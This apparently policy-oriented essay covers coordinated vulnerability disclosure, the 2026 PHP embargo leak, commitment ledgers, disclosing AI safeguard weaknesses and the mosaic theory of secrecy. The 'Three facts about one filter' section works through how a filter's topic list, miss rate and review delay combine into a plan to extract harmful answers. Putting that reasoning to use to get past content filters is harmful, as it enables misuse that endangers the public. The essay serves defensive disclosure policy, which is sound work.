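Software security has a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which does not depend on a statute or a protective label. Someone who finds a weakness reports it privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes it after the fix or after a deadline, whichever comes first. The nuclear rule on corrected defects also makes publication depend on repair, but it sets no deadline.

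### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets a stranger take over a popular home router. She sends the manufacturer a private report with enough detail to reproduce the attack. The manufacturer acknowledges the report, and its engineers triage it by checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is.

Triaging reports of security flaws can take a lot of work. About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. Its security team published 15 flaws between July and October 2026 and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

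Next the engineers write and test a fix. If they can't find one, CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends mitigation, which for the router might mean telling owners to switch off the affected feature. The manufacturer then releases the update with a description of the flaw. Leaving out the description would hide little, because an attacker can compare the old and new software and work out what changed. The description includes a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue, so everyone can tell which flaw an update repairs. It usually also credits the researcher, who may receive no other reward.

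If the manufacturer never replies, whoever found the weakness can warn it and publish anyway, or turn to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre first tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It then contacts the manufacturer and starts planning for publication.

### The deadlines in use

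Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It will negotiate the date, and it may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. The 45-day period was controversial from the start. GovTech quoted the security trainer Alan Paller's objection that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team can hold back the details for up to 30 more days while people install the update. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security company, allows 120 days, refuses extensions, and cuts the deadline to seven days once attackers are exploiting the flaw. Distributors of the Linux operating system share reports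 on a private mailing list that has long capped embargoes at 14 days. They use the list mostly to package fixes, which takes less time than developing them.

Project Zero changed its policy in July 2025 because fixes were getting stuck between companies. A chip company may send a patch to a phone maker, but the phone's owner is exposed until the phone maker passes it on and the owner installs it, as Willis (2025) explained for the team. The team now names the affected vendor and product and gives the deadline within about a week of each report. For example, its list shows a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Anyone can see how long Apple has known, but the entry gives no technical details. Google expected these notices to have no effect on attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With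 New Policy*.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has set deadlines for reporting flaws to officials, but not for publishing them. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn a national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. It must send them a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users. It need not report a flaw that nobody is exploiting. The Act covers hardware and software products, so a chatbot offered only as an online service would mostly fall outside it.

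### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

The main economic evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010). The paper combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and estimated that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

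Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day, so the average wait is 100 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days.

That is a big effect, but the study measured the effect of publication, and a deadline is only a threat to publish. The threat probably works for the same reason, since the vendor wants to avoid the embarrassment of having no patch when the flaw is published. The study was also observational, so the flaws that became public may differ from those that stayed secret in ways the records don't capture. The data come from the early 2000s, when many vendors took security less seriously.

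Project Zero's own figures, published in 2022, also suggest that deadlines speed up fixes. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, and only one flaw that year remained unfixed after both the deadline and a 14-day grace period. The figures have no comparison group, though, and some vendors may have prioritized Project Zero's reports over equally serious ones from people who set no deadline.

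Even a well-timed release can do harm, because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers and found that a patch for a previously secret flaw set off a spike in attacks, which then declined.

### How the PHP embargo leaked

In 2024, a developer repairing something else in PHP saw signs of a memory fault that might let an attacker take over a server. Nobody had a working attack, every proposed fix risked breaking something, and the security team worked by consensus. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months, which the PHP Foundation later called "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI independently reported the same fault. The repair became the top priority, and its release was planned for 22 October, 72 days after the reports.

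The PHP maintainers had to share the secret, because other organisations package their source code for users. The fix had to pass through several Linux distributors and the suppliers of ready-made server images, as Barnes describes in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026). The team also told firewall companies such as Cloudflare, so they could protect sites that were slow to update. Nearly 100 vendors were under the embargo, according to PHP Foundation board member Nils Adermann, quoted in Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026).

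The secret came out in several ways within about a day:

- On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. One person who had posted them on a forum apologised afterwards and said they had not known of any embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.
- Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread and sped up other people's attempts to build an attack, as Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports.
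- At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, the software supplier Chainguard released repaired PHP images, more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

The PHP team had already moved the release forward by a day. It could not go faster because distributors were still packaging the fix.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release, saying that other security vendors had confirmed attacks, that the guidelines allow early release in that case, and that anyone could download the repaired images. Adermann replied that the vendors had seen only failed probes. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard told the group. Barnes sides with Adermann and argues that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

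That seems right as a general rule, but Lorenc's other argument is harder to dismiss. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. By Lorenc's account, the company found the fault that night, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. An attacker who heard the rumour could have done the same. Someone may have, since Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

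The damage was smaller than many people feared. Mass attacks began shortly after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none had worked yet (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Six days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls.

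Many sites also remained open to attack after the release. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate by Cisco's researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never get the patch.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, concludes that the embargo "largely held", while admitting that luck helped because the flaws were hard to exploit. That verdict is fair, since around a hundred organisations kept a very valuable secret for weeks and the largest hosts had time to prepare. But the secrecy failed in the last two days, when the most people knew and the fix was nearly ready.

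In November a security company published details of another serious flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) blames the race to be first with a blog post. An embargo among AI developers would have the same problem, so the developers should agree beforehand on who may end it early and what counts as proof of an attack.

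### Proving later what somebody knew

A finder who has to stay quiet can still leave evidence of what they know by making a cryptographic commitment. They publish a cryptographic hash of the report, the same kind of code a regulator could use to detect changes in a developer's files. When the embargo ends, they publish the text, and anyone can hash it and check that the codes match.

It works because there is no known practical way to find a second text with the same hash, so the finder can't swap in a better report later. The hash also keeps the text secret, unless the text is easy to guess. Take the invented flaw from earlier, "The output filter reads only the last 3,000 words". A rival who suspected something of the kind could hash the sentence with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 until one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string before hashing:

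commitment = hash(random string + text)

The finder keeps the string secret and publishes it with the text.

Anthropic uses commitments for the flaws its Claude models find in other people's software. When it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so it could not describe them. Outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger with one hash for each finding and adds details in stages. Until Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about a flaw, the entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that outside security firms help check the findings and notify the maintainers.

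The date is weaker evidence than the hash. It comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. A reader can be sure only that the text existed by the time the hash appeared in public, and needs a dated copy of the ledger to prove when that was. Commitments also don't show that a report is correct. Somebody could commit to many guesses and reveal only the few that turned out well, so it matters that the ledger lists every entry, including those whose text Anthropic never reveals.

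The ledger also shows how AI is straining the 90-day custom. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629 of them, or about one in eight. Nearly three weeks after the ledger's launch, VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline unpublished and that 168 more would reach it within a month. It also found Anthropic's policy contradictory about what happens on day 90. Publishing on time would give attackers a long list of unpatched flaws, many of them in software that a few volunteers maintain. But vendors will stop taking a deadline seriously if the finder doesn't keep to it. OpenAI avoided this dilemma in 2025 by leaving its timelines open-ended by default, but this gives it less leverage over slow vendors.

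Commitments would suit AI safeguard reports. A developer could publish a separate hash for each paragraph it removes from the public summary. In March, after repairing the filter, it would release the paragraph about the 3,000-word limit, and readers could use the hash to confirm that the developer had not rewritten the paragraph since February to make the flaw look smaller.

### One weakness, several companies

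A weakness in an AI safeguard may not have one obvious vendor, as a router flaw normally does, because the same trick often works on models from different companies. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that one family of attacks worked to varying degrees on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they told the companies before publishing. If a finder tells only one developer, that developer's fix and announcement may prompt attackers to try the trick on the others.

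Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that model developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) goes further by arguing that outsiders should be able to start the process. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports about a broad range of flaws, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it may affect, roughly as CERT/CC does for software. With that infrastructure, academics would not have to find the right contact at every company, and small developers would not be left out.

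Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 organisations independently had a 1% chance of leaking during an embargo, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With five organisations it would be about 5%. Real leaks aren't independent, but AI still has the advantage that fewer organisations need to be told. Only a handful of companies run the most capable closed models, so someone who finds a weakness could tell all of them and still keep the group small.

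Deciding when to publish a weakness is harder for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair every downloaded copy. The developer can release a better version, but people who want the old one will keep it. Warnings about these models are partly for the companies that host them, which can add their own filters.

### What counts as a fix

Software engineers can usually point to the lines of code that caused a flaw and show that the new lines behave correctly. They may still have to search the rest of the code for similar flaws. Volker Dusch of the PHP team told Barnes that the same pattern could occur in many places, and that missing one would have meant another release.

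An AI safeguard often has no faulty lines of code to correct. A developer that learns of a new jailbreak typically retrains a classifier on examples of it. When Anthropic tested this kind of response, successful attacks became much rarer but did not stop, and false alarms rose. Whether the weakness counts as fixed depends on what rate of successful attacks is tolerable. A developer should set that rate and a limit on false alarms before it starts work, because otherwise it could call any improvement a fix.

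Someone then has to test the fix. The original finder is a natural choice because they know the attack best, and a second tester should try variations that the developer did not train on. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/*n*. A hundred failures would be consistent with an attack that works 3% of the time, so an attacker who can try it a thousand times could succeed about 30 times. Six hundred failures would lower the limit to 0.5%. This calculation holds only for attempts like those the tester made, and a real attacker will change tactics.

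A fix can also stop working when the model is updated, because the new version may have a different classifier or respond differently to the old attack. The developer should therefore keep a permanent set of tests covering every reported weakness and run it before each release. Software developers routinely do this for bugs, and for a statistical system it may be the only way to know whether a fix still works six months later.

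### A fair deadline for safeguards

A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can update every user at once. It doesn't have to wait for Debian to package a fix or for a million site owners to install it, so it has less need of Project Zero's extra 30 days. Frontier developers also have far more money and staff than the PHP Foundation, which is another reason for short deadlines.

Some repairs require a new kind of defence, and Anthropic allows itself weeks or months for these. A reasonable rule might give a developer 30 days before publication, extended to 90 if an outside tester agrees that retraining the existing filters is not enough. If several companies are affected, the period should start when the last of them receives the report, and the finder should have a deadline for telling them all.

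Deciding what to publish when the deadline passes is harder. A site owner who learns the details of a PHP flaw can block the attack or take the site offline, but the public can do nothing useful with a working method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot. For the most dangerous weaknesses, the notice published at the deadline should therefore leave out the method but include which model is affected, how serious the weakness is, when the developer learned of it and the fact that it remains unrepaired. If the developer of the 3,000-word filter missed its promised date in March, the notice could state that the repair of a serious weakness in the filter was overdue, without giving the number 3,000.

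Project Zero publishes a similar notice at the beginning of the process, but the PHP case is a reason for an AI regulator to be cautious about copying that too. Chainguard found the flaw in one night with only a hint about which software to examine. Project Zero designed its notices in 2025, before AI models were this good at finding flaws. It expected that the notices would not help attackers, which may no longer be true. An early notice about an AI safeguard should probably name the developer and the date but not the part of the system affected.

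### Bounties, nondisclosure terms and government testers

Developers pay outsiders to find weaknesses, and often ask them to keep quiet about what they find. In a version of its bounty terms posted on HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, Anthropic said that it fully supported researchers' right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing. But the terms also forbade researchers to reveal even that a flaw existed until they had written confirmation from the company, and the passage set no deadline for giving it. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaks of its biological safeguards went further and put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement.

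There is good reason to keep a method that defeats a biological filter secret, but that reason doesn't cover the fact that somebody found one or how long the repair took. Security researchers have been wary of nondisclosure terms for years. CERT/CC tells people to consider the legal implications of a nondisclosure agreement before they report a flaw, and VulnCheck won't take part in programmes that prohibit publication. A company that imposes such terms can lose good testers. Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer researchers a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Without one, a researcher who refuses the bounty terms may risk losing their account or being sued for testing at all.

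Companies can also loosen these terms after signing them. The partners who got early access to Claude Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems had at first asked for confidentiality, but Tech Brew reports that Anthropic later adapted the agreements so that partners could share important findings more widely. A simple improvement for a bounty would be for the company's permission to take effect automatically after 90 days for everything except the method.

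Government testers already work much like private finders. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had privately reported two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a weakness that led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would not have fixed the underlying problem.

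The public knows about these reports because the companies chose to describe them, in their own words, after making the repairs. Neither company had a published deadline, and a developer that had ignored a report would have had little reason to mention it. A government institute could publish a hash of each report on the day it sends the report to the developer, and publish the text once the developer has repaired the weakness. The public would then know that a report exists without relying on the developer to mention it, and the hash would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

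## Can harmless facts add up to a dangerous document?

A developer can cut a dangerous paragraph from its public summary and still reveal the contents if readers can work them out from other things it has published. This is called compilation risk, or the mosaic theory in lawsuits over government records. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, points out that nobody disputes that small facts become more revealing in combination. People disagree about using this as an argument, for instance that an agency should withhold a harmless-looking fact because a stranger might combine it with other information.

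### The rules on combining facts

*Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration's order on classified information, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts. NASA's version of the test, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), requires that the collection reveal "an additional association or relationship" that itself qualifies for classification, and that the individual items not already reveal it.

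A 1978 lawsuit shows how the order of harmless facts can be sensitive. The plaintiff had requested the titles of the National Security Council's study and decision memoranda since January 1969. Many of the titles were unclassified, but the council had listed them by date, so a foreign analyst could have seen what worried the president and when. The court let the government withhold the whole list but left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order, which would have removed little besides the sensitive chronology.

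*Classification of Compilations of Information*, an essay first published in 1992 in a journal for classification specialists, questions whether collections of information should be classified at all. It argues that if the whole is secret, at least one piece must be secret too, because an adversary who can get every piece can put them together. On this view, an official who finds that public facts add up to a secret has probably misjudged whether one of those facts should be public. The essay also cites a puzzle about missile silos. If the location of one silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, it is unclear whether a list of 23 is secret, or a list of 499.

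The essay treats a collection differently if the compiler has added something, such as an expert's judgement about which facts matter. The collection then contains new information, and officials can assess it like any other.

Under the nuclear rules in section 73.22(h) of the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who removes the Safeguards Information label from a document must take care that nobody can combine the text with "other unprotected information" to recover what is still protected. Suppose a plant wants to release an old drawing of its alarm wiring. If a building permit in the county's files shows that the plant never moved the wiring, the drawing should stay protected. The section doesn't explain how to carry out this check or how far to search.

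An AI law would do better to copy the nuclear clause than the classification order's provision, because the nuclear clause is easier to defend. It withholds information that is not yet public, while the order can also be used to classify a compilation of facts that may already be public.

### What judges have accepted

The image of a mosaic comes from the courts. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), judges compared intelligence work to assembling a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces. The leading decision is *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme that paid for research on drugs and brainwashing at 80 institutions. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the CIA could withhold the researchers' names and those of institutions that had objected to disclosure. Although an institution's name is not very sensitive on its own, someone who knew the field could often deduce from it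 which scientist had done the work.

The CIA's claim in *Sims* was fairly specific, since it is easy to see how a university and a research topic could identify a person. The government made a broader claim after the attacks of September 2001, when it refused to name the people it had detained. There were more than 700 detainees, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Detainee names stay secret to protect 'national security'* (2004). In the D.C. Circuit's *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), the government argued that a full list would show terrorist groups how the investigation was going, and the majority deferred to its judgement.

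The majority also accepted the government's assurance that the detainees were free to contact the press. If so, a terrorist group could have learned of many arrests one at a time, and only the complete list remained secret. Judge Tatel dissented, arguing that the public had a strong interest in how the government treated the detainees, especially as the requesters had offered ample evidence of wrongdoing (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2003). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

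The same idea came up in an earlier case, when a newspaper reporter asked the Army for the readiness ratings of its 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's rating was unclassified. The trial judge ordered the ratings released, noting that different people could request them one by one. The appeals court reversed in 1982, relying on affidavits from three generals. By then the Army had changed its regulation to classify each unit's rating. The change made sense, because the full set would not have stayed secret for long if the Army had kept giving out individual ratings.

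### Pozen's objection

David Pozen, then a law student, wrote the first detailed study of the argument, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He considers the theory "essentially valid". But agencies pressed it harder after 2001, and he objects that they have applied it in ways that are "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse. He wants judges to examine such claims more closely.

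The claims are hard to test because an agency tells the judge that an unnamed reader, who may hold other unnamed facts, could draw some damaging conclusion, and the judge can't show that no such reader exists. Almost any fact could support such a conclusion when combined with others, so a judge who accepts the argument in this form has no obvious basis for rejecting it in other cases.

The best reply is in *Sims*, where the Supreme Court observed that merely explaining why a fact must stay secret could tell a foreign intelligence agency something valuable. It added that the CIA's director, unlike judges, knows "the whole picture". The first point is right and also applies to AI. A developer that publicly explained why a particular number was dangerous might have to describe the attack it was worried about.

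But that is a reason to give the explanation in private, and judges in FOIA cases can already read disputed records in private. The second point, about expertise, is harder to answer in a courtroom. It would matter less for AI safeguard reports if a cleared reviewer who knew how the safeguards worked checked the claim.

Courts sometimes insist that an agency explain itself properly. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), a requester wanted FBI records about the bureau's thinking on the mosaic theory. The D.C. Circuit reversed a ruling for the FBI because the bureau had not adequately explained how it had handled the files.

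### The nine substations

In early 2013 Jon Wellinghoff, then chairman of FERC, had his staff work out which electrical substations mattered most to the national grid and simulate what would happen if they failed. That summer and autumn he and his staff presented the results to utilities and federal officials. On 13 March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported their conclusion that saboteurs who destroyed nine substations on a very hot day could black out the country from coast to coast for weeks or months (summarised in Kuckro, 2015, *FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid*).

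Wellinghoff said he had told a journalist only the general nature of the weaknesses, and that the analysis was unclassified because it came from public sources. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) gives reasons to doubt that defence. FERC's model of the grid included utility data that the agency had historically treated as critical infrastructure information. The staff had also added a great deal by choosing the substations and simulating the failures. One senior official wrote that the analysis "approximates and optimizes attacks" and would make "a very nice road map" for an attacker.

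The inspector general warned in April 2014 that the material might be classified, but in August the Department of Energy ruled that it was not. Its classifiers found that the analysis assumed peak demand, the failure of every safety system and no ability to rebuild. They thought that even then the grid would break into islands that still had power. The inspector general accepted the ruling but noted that FERC's staff had described the results to officials as potentially devastating, and then described them to the classifiers as "hypothetical".

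The inspector general concluded that FERC's controls were "severely lacking". Staff had labelled versions of the analysis inconsistently, and someone had taken parts of it out of the building on a personal laptop without permission. Officials had raised the question of classification several times, but nearly a year passed before anyone asked for a formal decision. The inspector general also found that some staff did not understand that combining public information can produce a classified document.

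Nobody had been eager to classify the document, with good reason, because most of the utility employees who had to protect the substations had no security clearance. The inspector general replied that the government had programmes for clearing such people. FERC instead relied on 106 signed nondisclosure agreements and found that it had no way to penalise a former official who disclosed the information.

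Saying that nine substations are enough reveals much less than identifying them. From the number, the public learns that the grid may be fragile, and an attacker learns that a small attack might be worth planning. Identifying the substations saves the attacker most of that planning. Wellinghoff told Kuckro that government reports had discussed critical parts of the grid since 1981, which is a fair defence of disclosing the number but a poor defence of identifying the substations.

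### Gorman's dissertation

Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University, made a similar document without any government data. Blumenfeld (2003) reported in the Washington Post that Gorman used material he found on the internet to map American businesses and the fibre-optic cables connecting them, and applied mathematical formulas to find the critical links. Richard Clarke, who had recently been the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said that Gorman should get his grade and then he and his professor "both should burn it".

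Officials who saw the map talked about classifying it. The university, which was seeking a good relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, decided that Gorman could publish only the most general parts of his work. It also made him and two colleagues work in a locked laboratory and take out their own rubbish.

The map was also useful to defenders. Gorman showed financial executives a single cable running into a Manhattan office and named 25 telecommunications companies that used it. A bank that bought service from two of them might have thought it had a backup, even though both relied on the same cable. The executives were alarmed enough to suggest that the laptop should not leave the building, but they also planned an exercise to find out how an attack would affect them. Michael Vatis, who had founded the government's infrastructure protection centre, acknowledged the danger of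 exposing a weakness before anyone had fixed it, but doubted that obscurity was "a winning strategy".

Gorman finished his doctorate in 2004. According to Rappaport, in *On the Map*, Gorman had assured the department that he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. He later co-founded a mapping company, and Homeland Security became one of its main clients. His arrangement was much like having a full version and a public summary, except that anyone with the same patience and skill could have rebuilt the full version from the same websites.

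### How often public data helps an attacker

Clarke and the executives reacted to one striking map. After federal agencies took many maps and databases offline in late 2001, RAND, a research organisation, tried to find out how common such dangers were. Its team searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe sensitive sites (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*). The team then asked whether an attacker could use each dataset and whether the same information was available elsewhere.

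RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reports that fewer than 6% of the federal datasets examined looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% looked both useful and hard to get elsewhere. That smaller group consisted of four databases, all of which agencies had already withdrawn. The study found none that were essential to an attacker. Attackers mostly need current details of a site's layout and guards, and they can get many of these by observing the site.

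These figures are good evidence against withholding maps wholesale, but weaker evidence about mosaics than they seem. RAND's study excluded any new information that someone might create by combining sources, which is what Gorman had done. It acknowledged that separate pieces could be worth more together, and advised officials to identify such pieces by working out specifically how an attacker would use them. It also made an exception for data that reveals a hidden choke point in a power or telecommunications network.

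RAND suggested that before restricting a dataset, officials ask whether it would help an attacker, whether the attacker could get it elsewhere, and whether the security gained would outweigh the loss to everyone else who uses it. The second question is especially important, but people who argue from the mosaic theory often skip it.

### Three facts about one filter

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer publishes three documents over a few months. Its public summary lists the subjects its filter covers. A research paper by its engineers reports that the filter misses 2% of disguised harmful requests. A job advertisement for reviewers mentions that staff look at an account within three days of its first blocked request. Each document has a sensible purpose, and a different department approved each one.

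Suppose an attacker needs 30 answers, 20 of them outside the filter's subjects. The list of subjects shows which 20 questions the attacker can ask openly, but doesn't help with the other ten. The miss rate implies about 50 attempts for each of those ten, which seems hopeless if the company closes accounts quickly. The review delay shows how long an account will last, but not what the attacker could get from it in that time.

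Together, the three facts make a plan. The attacker asks the 20 open questions first, because they don't start the clock. Then come three days of disguised requests. At 200 a day, that makes 600 attempts:

600 × 0.02 = 12 expected answers

The attacker needs ten answers and has about a 75% chance of getting at least that many. If staff reviewed accounts within one day, the attacker could make only 200 attempts and would expect four answers, so the chance of getting ten would be under 1%. The attacker can learn from the three publications that one account is probably enough and in what order to make the attempts, but the publications don't weaken the filter.

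The calculation rests on assumptions that favor the attacker. It treats attempts as independent, and it uses an average miss rate from a test, which may not hold for ten particular questions. But an attacker could discover the filter's subjects by asking a few questions and measure the delay by sacrificing an account. Hiding the three-day figure would therefore add only a little protection.

Making the combination harmless would be better. If the system automatically suspended an account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker would get, on average, less than half an answer from the ten difficult questions before losing the account. Some legitimate biologists would also lose access until somebody reviewed their accounts. But the developer could publish all three facts, including the delay, which customers and regulators have good reason to know about.

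### What AI tools change

The 1992 essay advises officials to assume that anyone reading a document is an expert who knows everything public on the subject. Few readers came close to that at the time. Even someone with little training now comes much closer with an AI model that can search, read and compare thousands of documents.

Chainguard's overnight discovery of the PHP flaw suggests that such a reader may need very little information. A hint that would once have started weeks of work apparently led Chainguard to the answer within hours, although its staff are experts and its chief executive had a reason to make the discovery sound easy.

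This weakens the argument for secrecy when every piece is already public and strengthens it when one piece is still private. When every piece is public, withholding the finished picture mainly makes an attacker do the work of assembling it. The essay concluded that this work alone could not justify classifying a collection. A machine can now do much of it, and secrecy would still keep the picture from defenders, such as the banks that shared a cable. When one piece is private, many more people could now make use of it if it got out.

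A developer also can't take back what it publishes, and people will later use better models to analyze it. This matters little for a filter the developer will soon replace, but more for facts that stay true for years, such as which kinds of attack its monitoring has never been able to detect.

AI also makes some mosaic claims testable, which partly answers Pozen. A reviewer could give a capable model the draft public summary and everything else the developer has published, ask it to work out the withheld facts, and then repeat the test without the disputed sentence. If the model found the three-day delay in 70 runs out of 100 with the sentence and in five without it, the developer would have evidence for removing it. If the results were the same, the mosaic claim would look weak.

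The reviewer should write the prompts, since a developer that wanted secrecy could steer the model towards the answer. Somebody must also check the model's conclusions against the full version, because models can reach convincing but wrong conclusions. A later model might succeed where today's fails, so a developer should repeat the test when it publishes something new or when models improve substantially.

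### Naming the missing piece

A reviewer can assess most claims of compilation risk without running an experiment. The developer should have to name the missing piece and the inference it enables. For the invented filter, the entry might read: "Remove the three-day review time. With the published list of subjects and the 2% miss rate, it shows that one account can probably get ten answers before anyone looks." The reviewer can check the arithmetic, look up the other two publications, and consider whether an attacker could easily learn the review time another way.

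The entry belongs in the full version because it describes the attack. The public summary only needs to state that the developer has removed a figure about response times because of what it would reveal when combined with other published facts. Once the automatic suspension is working, the inference no longer holds and the developer can publish the figure.

A developer might claim that the whole chapter on monitoring "could assist an adversary when combined with other available information". This doesn't specify which information in the chapter is sensitive or what an adversary could infer from it, and a developer could write the same sentence about any chapter in the report. The reviewer should send the claim back, and if the developer can't give a more specific reason, the chapter should be published.

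## How have protective labels been misused, and what checks exist?

A vague claim that disclosure would be dangerous is hard to test when only the agency has read the document. Auditors, congressional investigators and employees have sometimes been able to test such claims and report the results. Much of their evidence concerns Sensitive Security Information (SSI) at TSA. They found SSI labels on harmless facts, but also found that TSA's leaders had published material its own specialists wanted to protect.

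### What auditors and Congress found at TSA

In 2004 TSA gave a House subcommittee written answers marked SSI, although a month earlier it had not treated the same information as sensitive. Two members of Congress asked GAO to investigate. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration* (2005) found that TSA had no written criteria for the label beyond the regulation and no record of how many documents carried it. TSA had also never used its written procedure for removing the label. TSA had already acknowledged "confusion and unnecessary classification" in an internal memo.

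The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, accepted GAO's recommendations but disputed its analysis. It said SSI was mainly a way to share information, such as giving screening procedures to 45,000 screeners who had no security clearance. It argued that a wrong label did the public no harm while a document stayed inside TSA, because staff would recheck the label if anyone requested the document. GAO rightly replied that the public might not know the document existed and so would be unlikely to request it. It added that requests take time and money.

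By late 2007 TSA had acted on all of GAO's recommendations. GAO reported that every programme office had an SSI coordinator and had to inspect its own use of the label periodically. Even so, several of the worst incidents in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014) happened in the next two years. The committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat issued the report together. It relies on internal emails and interviews with Andrew Colsky, who had run TSA's SSI office, and his deputy, Robert Metzler.

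In October 2009, news organisations requested a video of Representative Jason Chaffetz going through an airport checkpoint. The SSI office found nothing in it that qualified for protection. The head of security operations objected, and TSA's chief counsel asked how quickly staff could "mask the pat-down". TSA released the video with the pat-down blurred. Colsky said he never learned what the objection was.

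Colsky also described "extreme pressure" to label embarrassing material about body scanners, but some of his account was second-hand. The video is better evidence because the emails survive.

TSA's leaders also released information against the SSI office's advice. In 2008 the public affairs staff put body-scanner images on TSA's blog after the SSI office had ruled them protected. Metzler said TSA wanted to respond to public concern about the machines. Yet the department later withheld 2,000 scanner images from a privacy group that requested them under FOIA. Also in 2008, TSA's head, Kip Hawley, released details of what air marshals had done on a particular flight, citing "real and timely security benefits". Colsky complained that he could no longer sign court papers confirming that information was SSI, because he might see it on the news the same day.

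Some of these releases may have been sensible. But TSA's rules required a written determination before SSI was released, and the agency's leaders sometimes wrote one late or not at all. As a result, Metzler's staff couldn't tell whether the decision to publish some scanner images also covered images in training documents, and they kept protecting the rest.

The law behind SSI forbids using the label to prevent embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency, error or a violation of law. The ban is worth having but hard to enforce, because an official who wants to hide something embarrassing can usually think of a security reason for withholding it.

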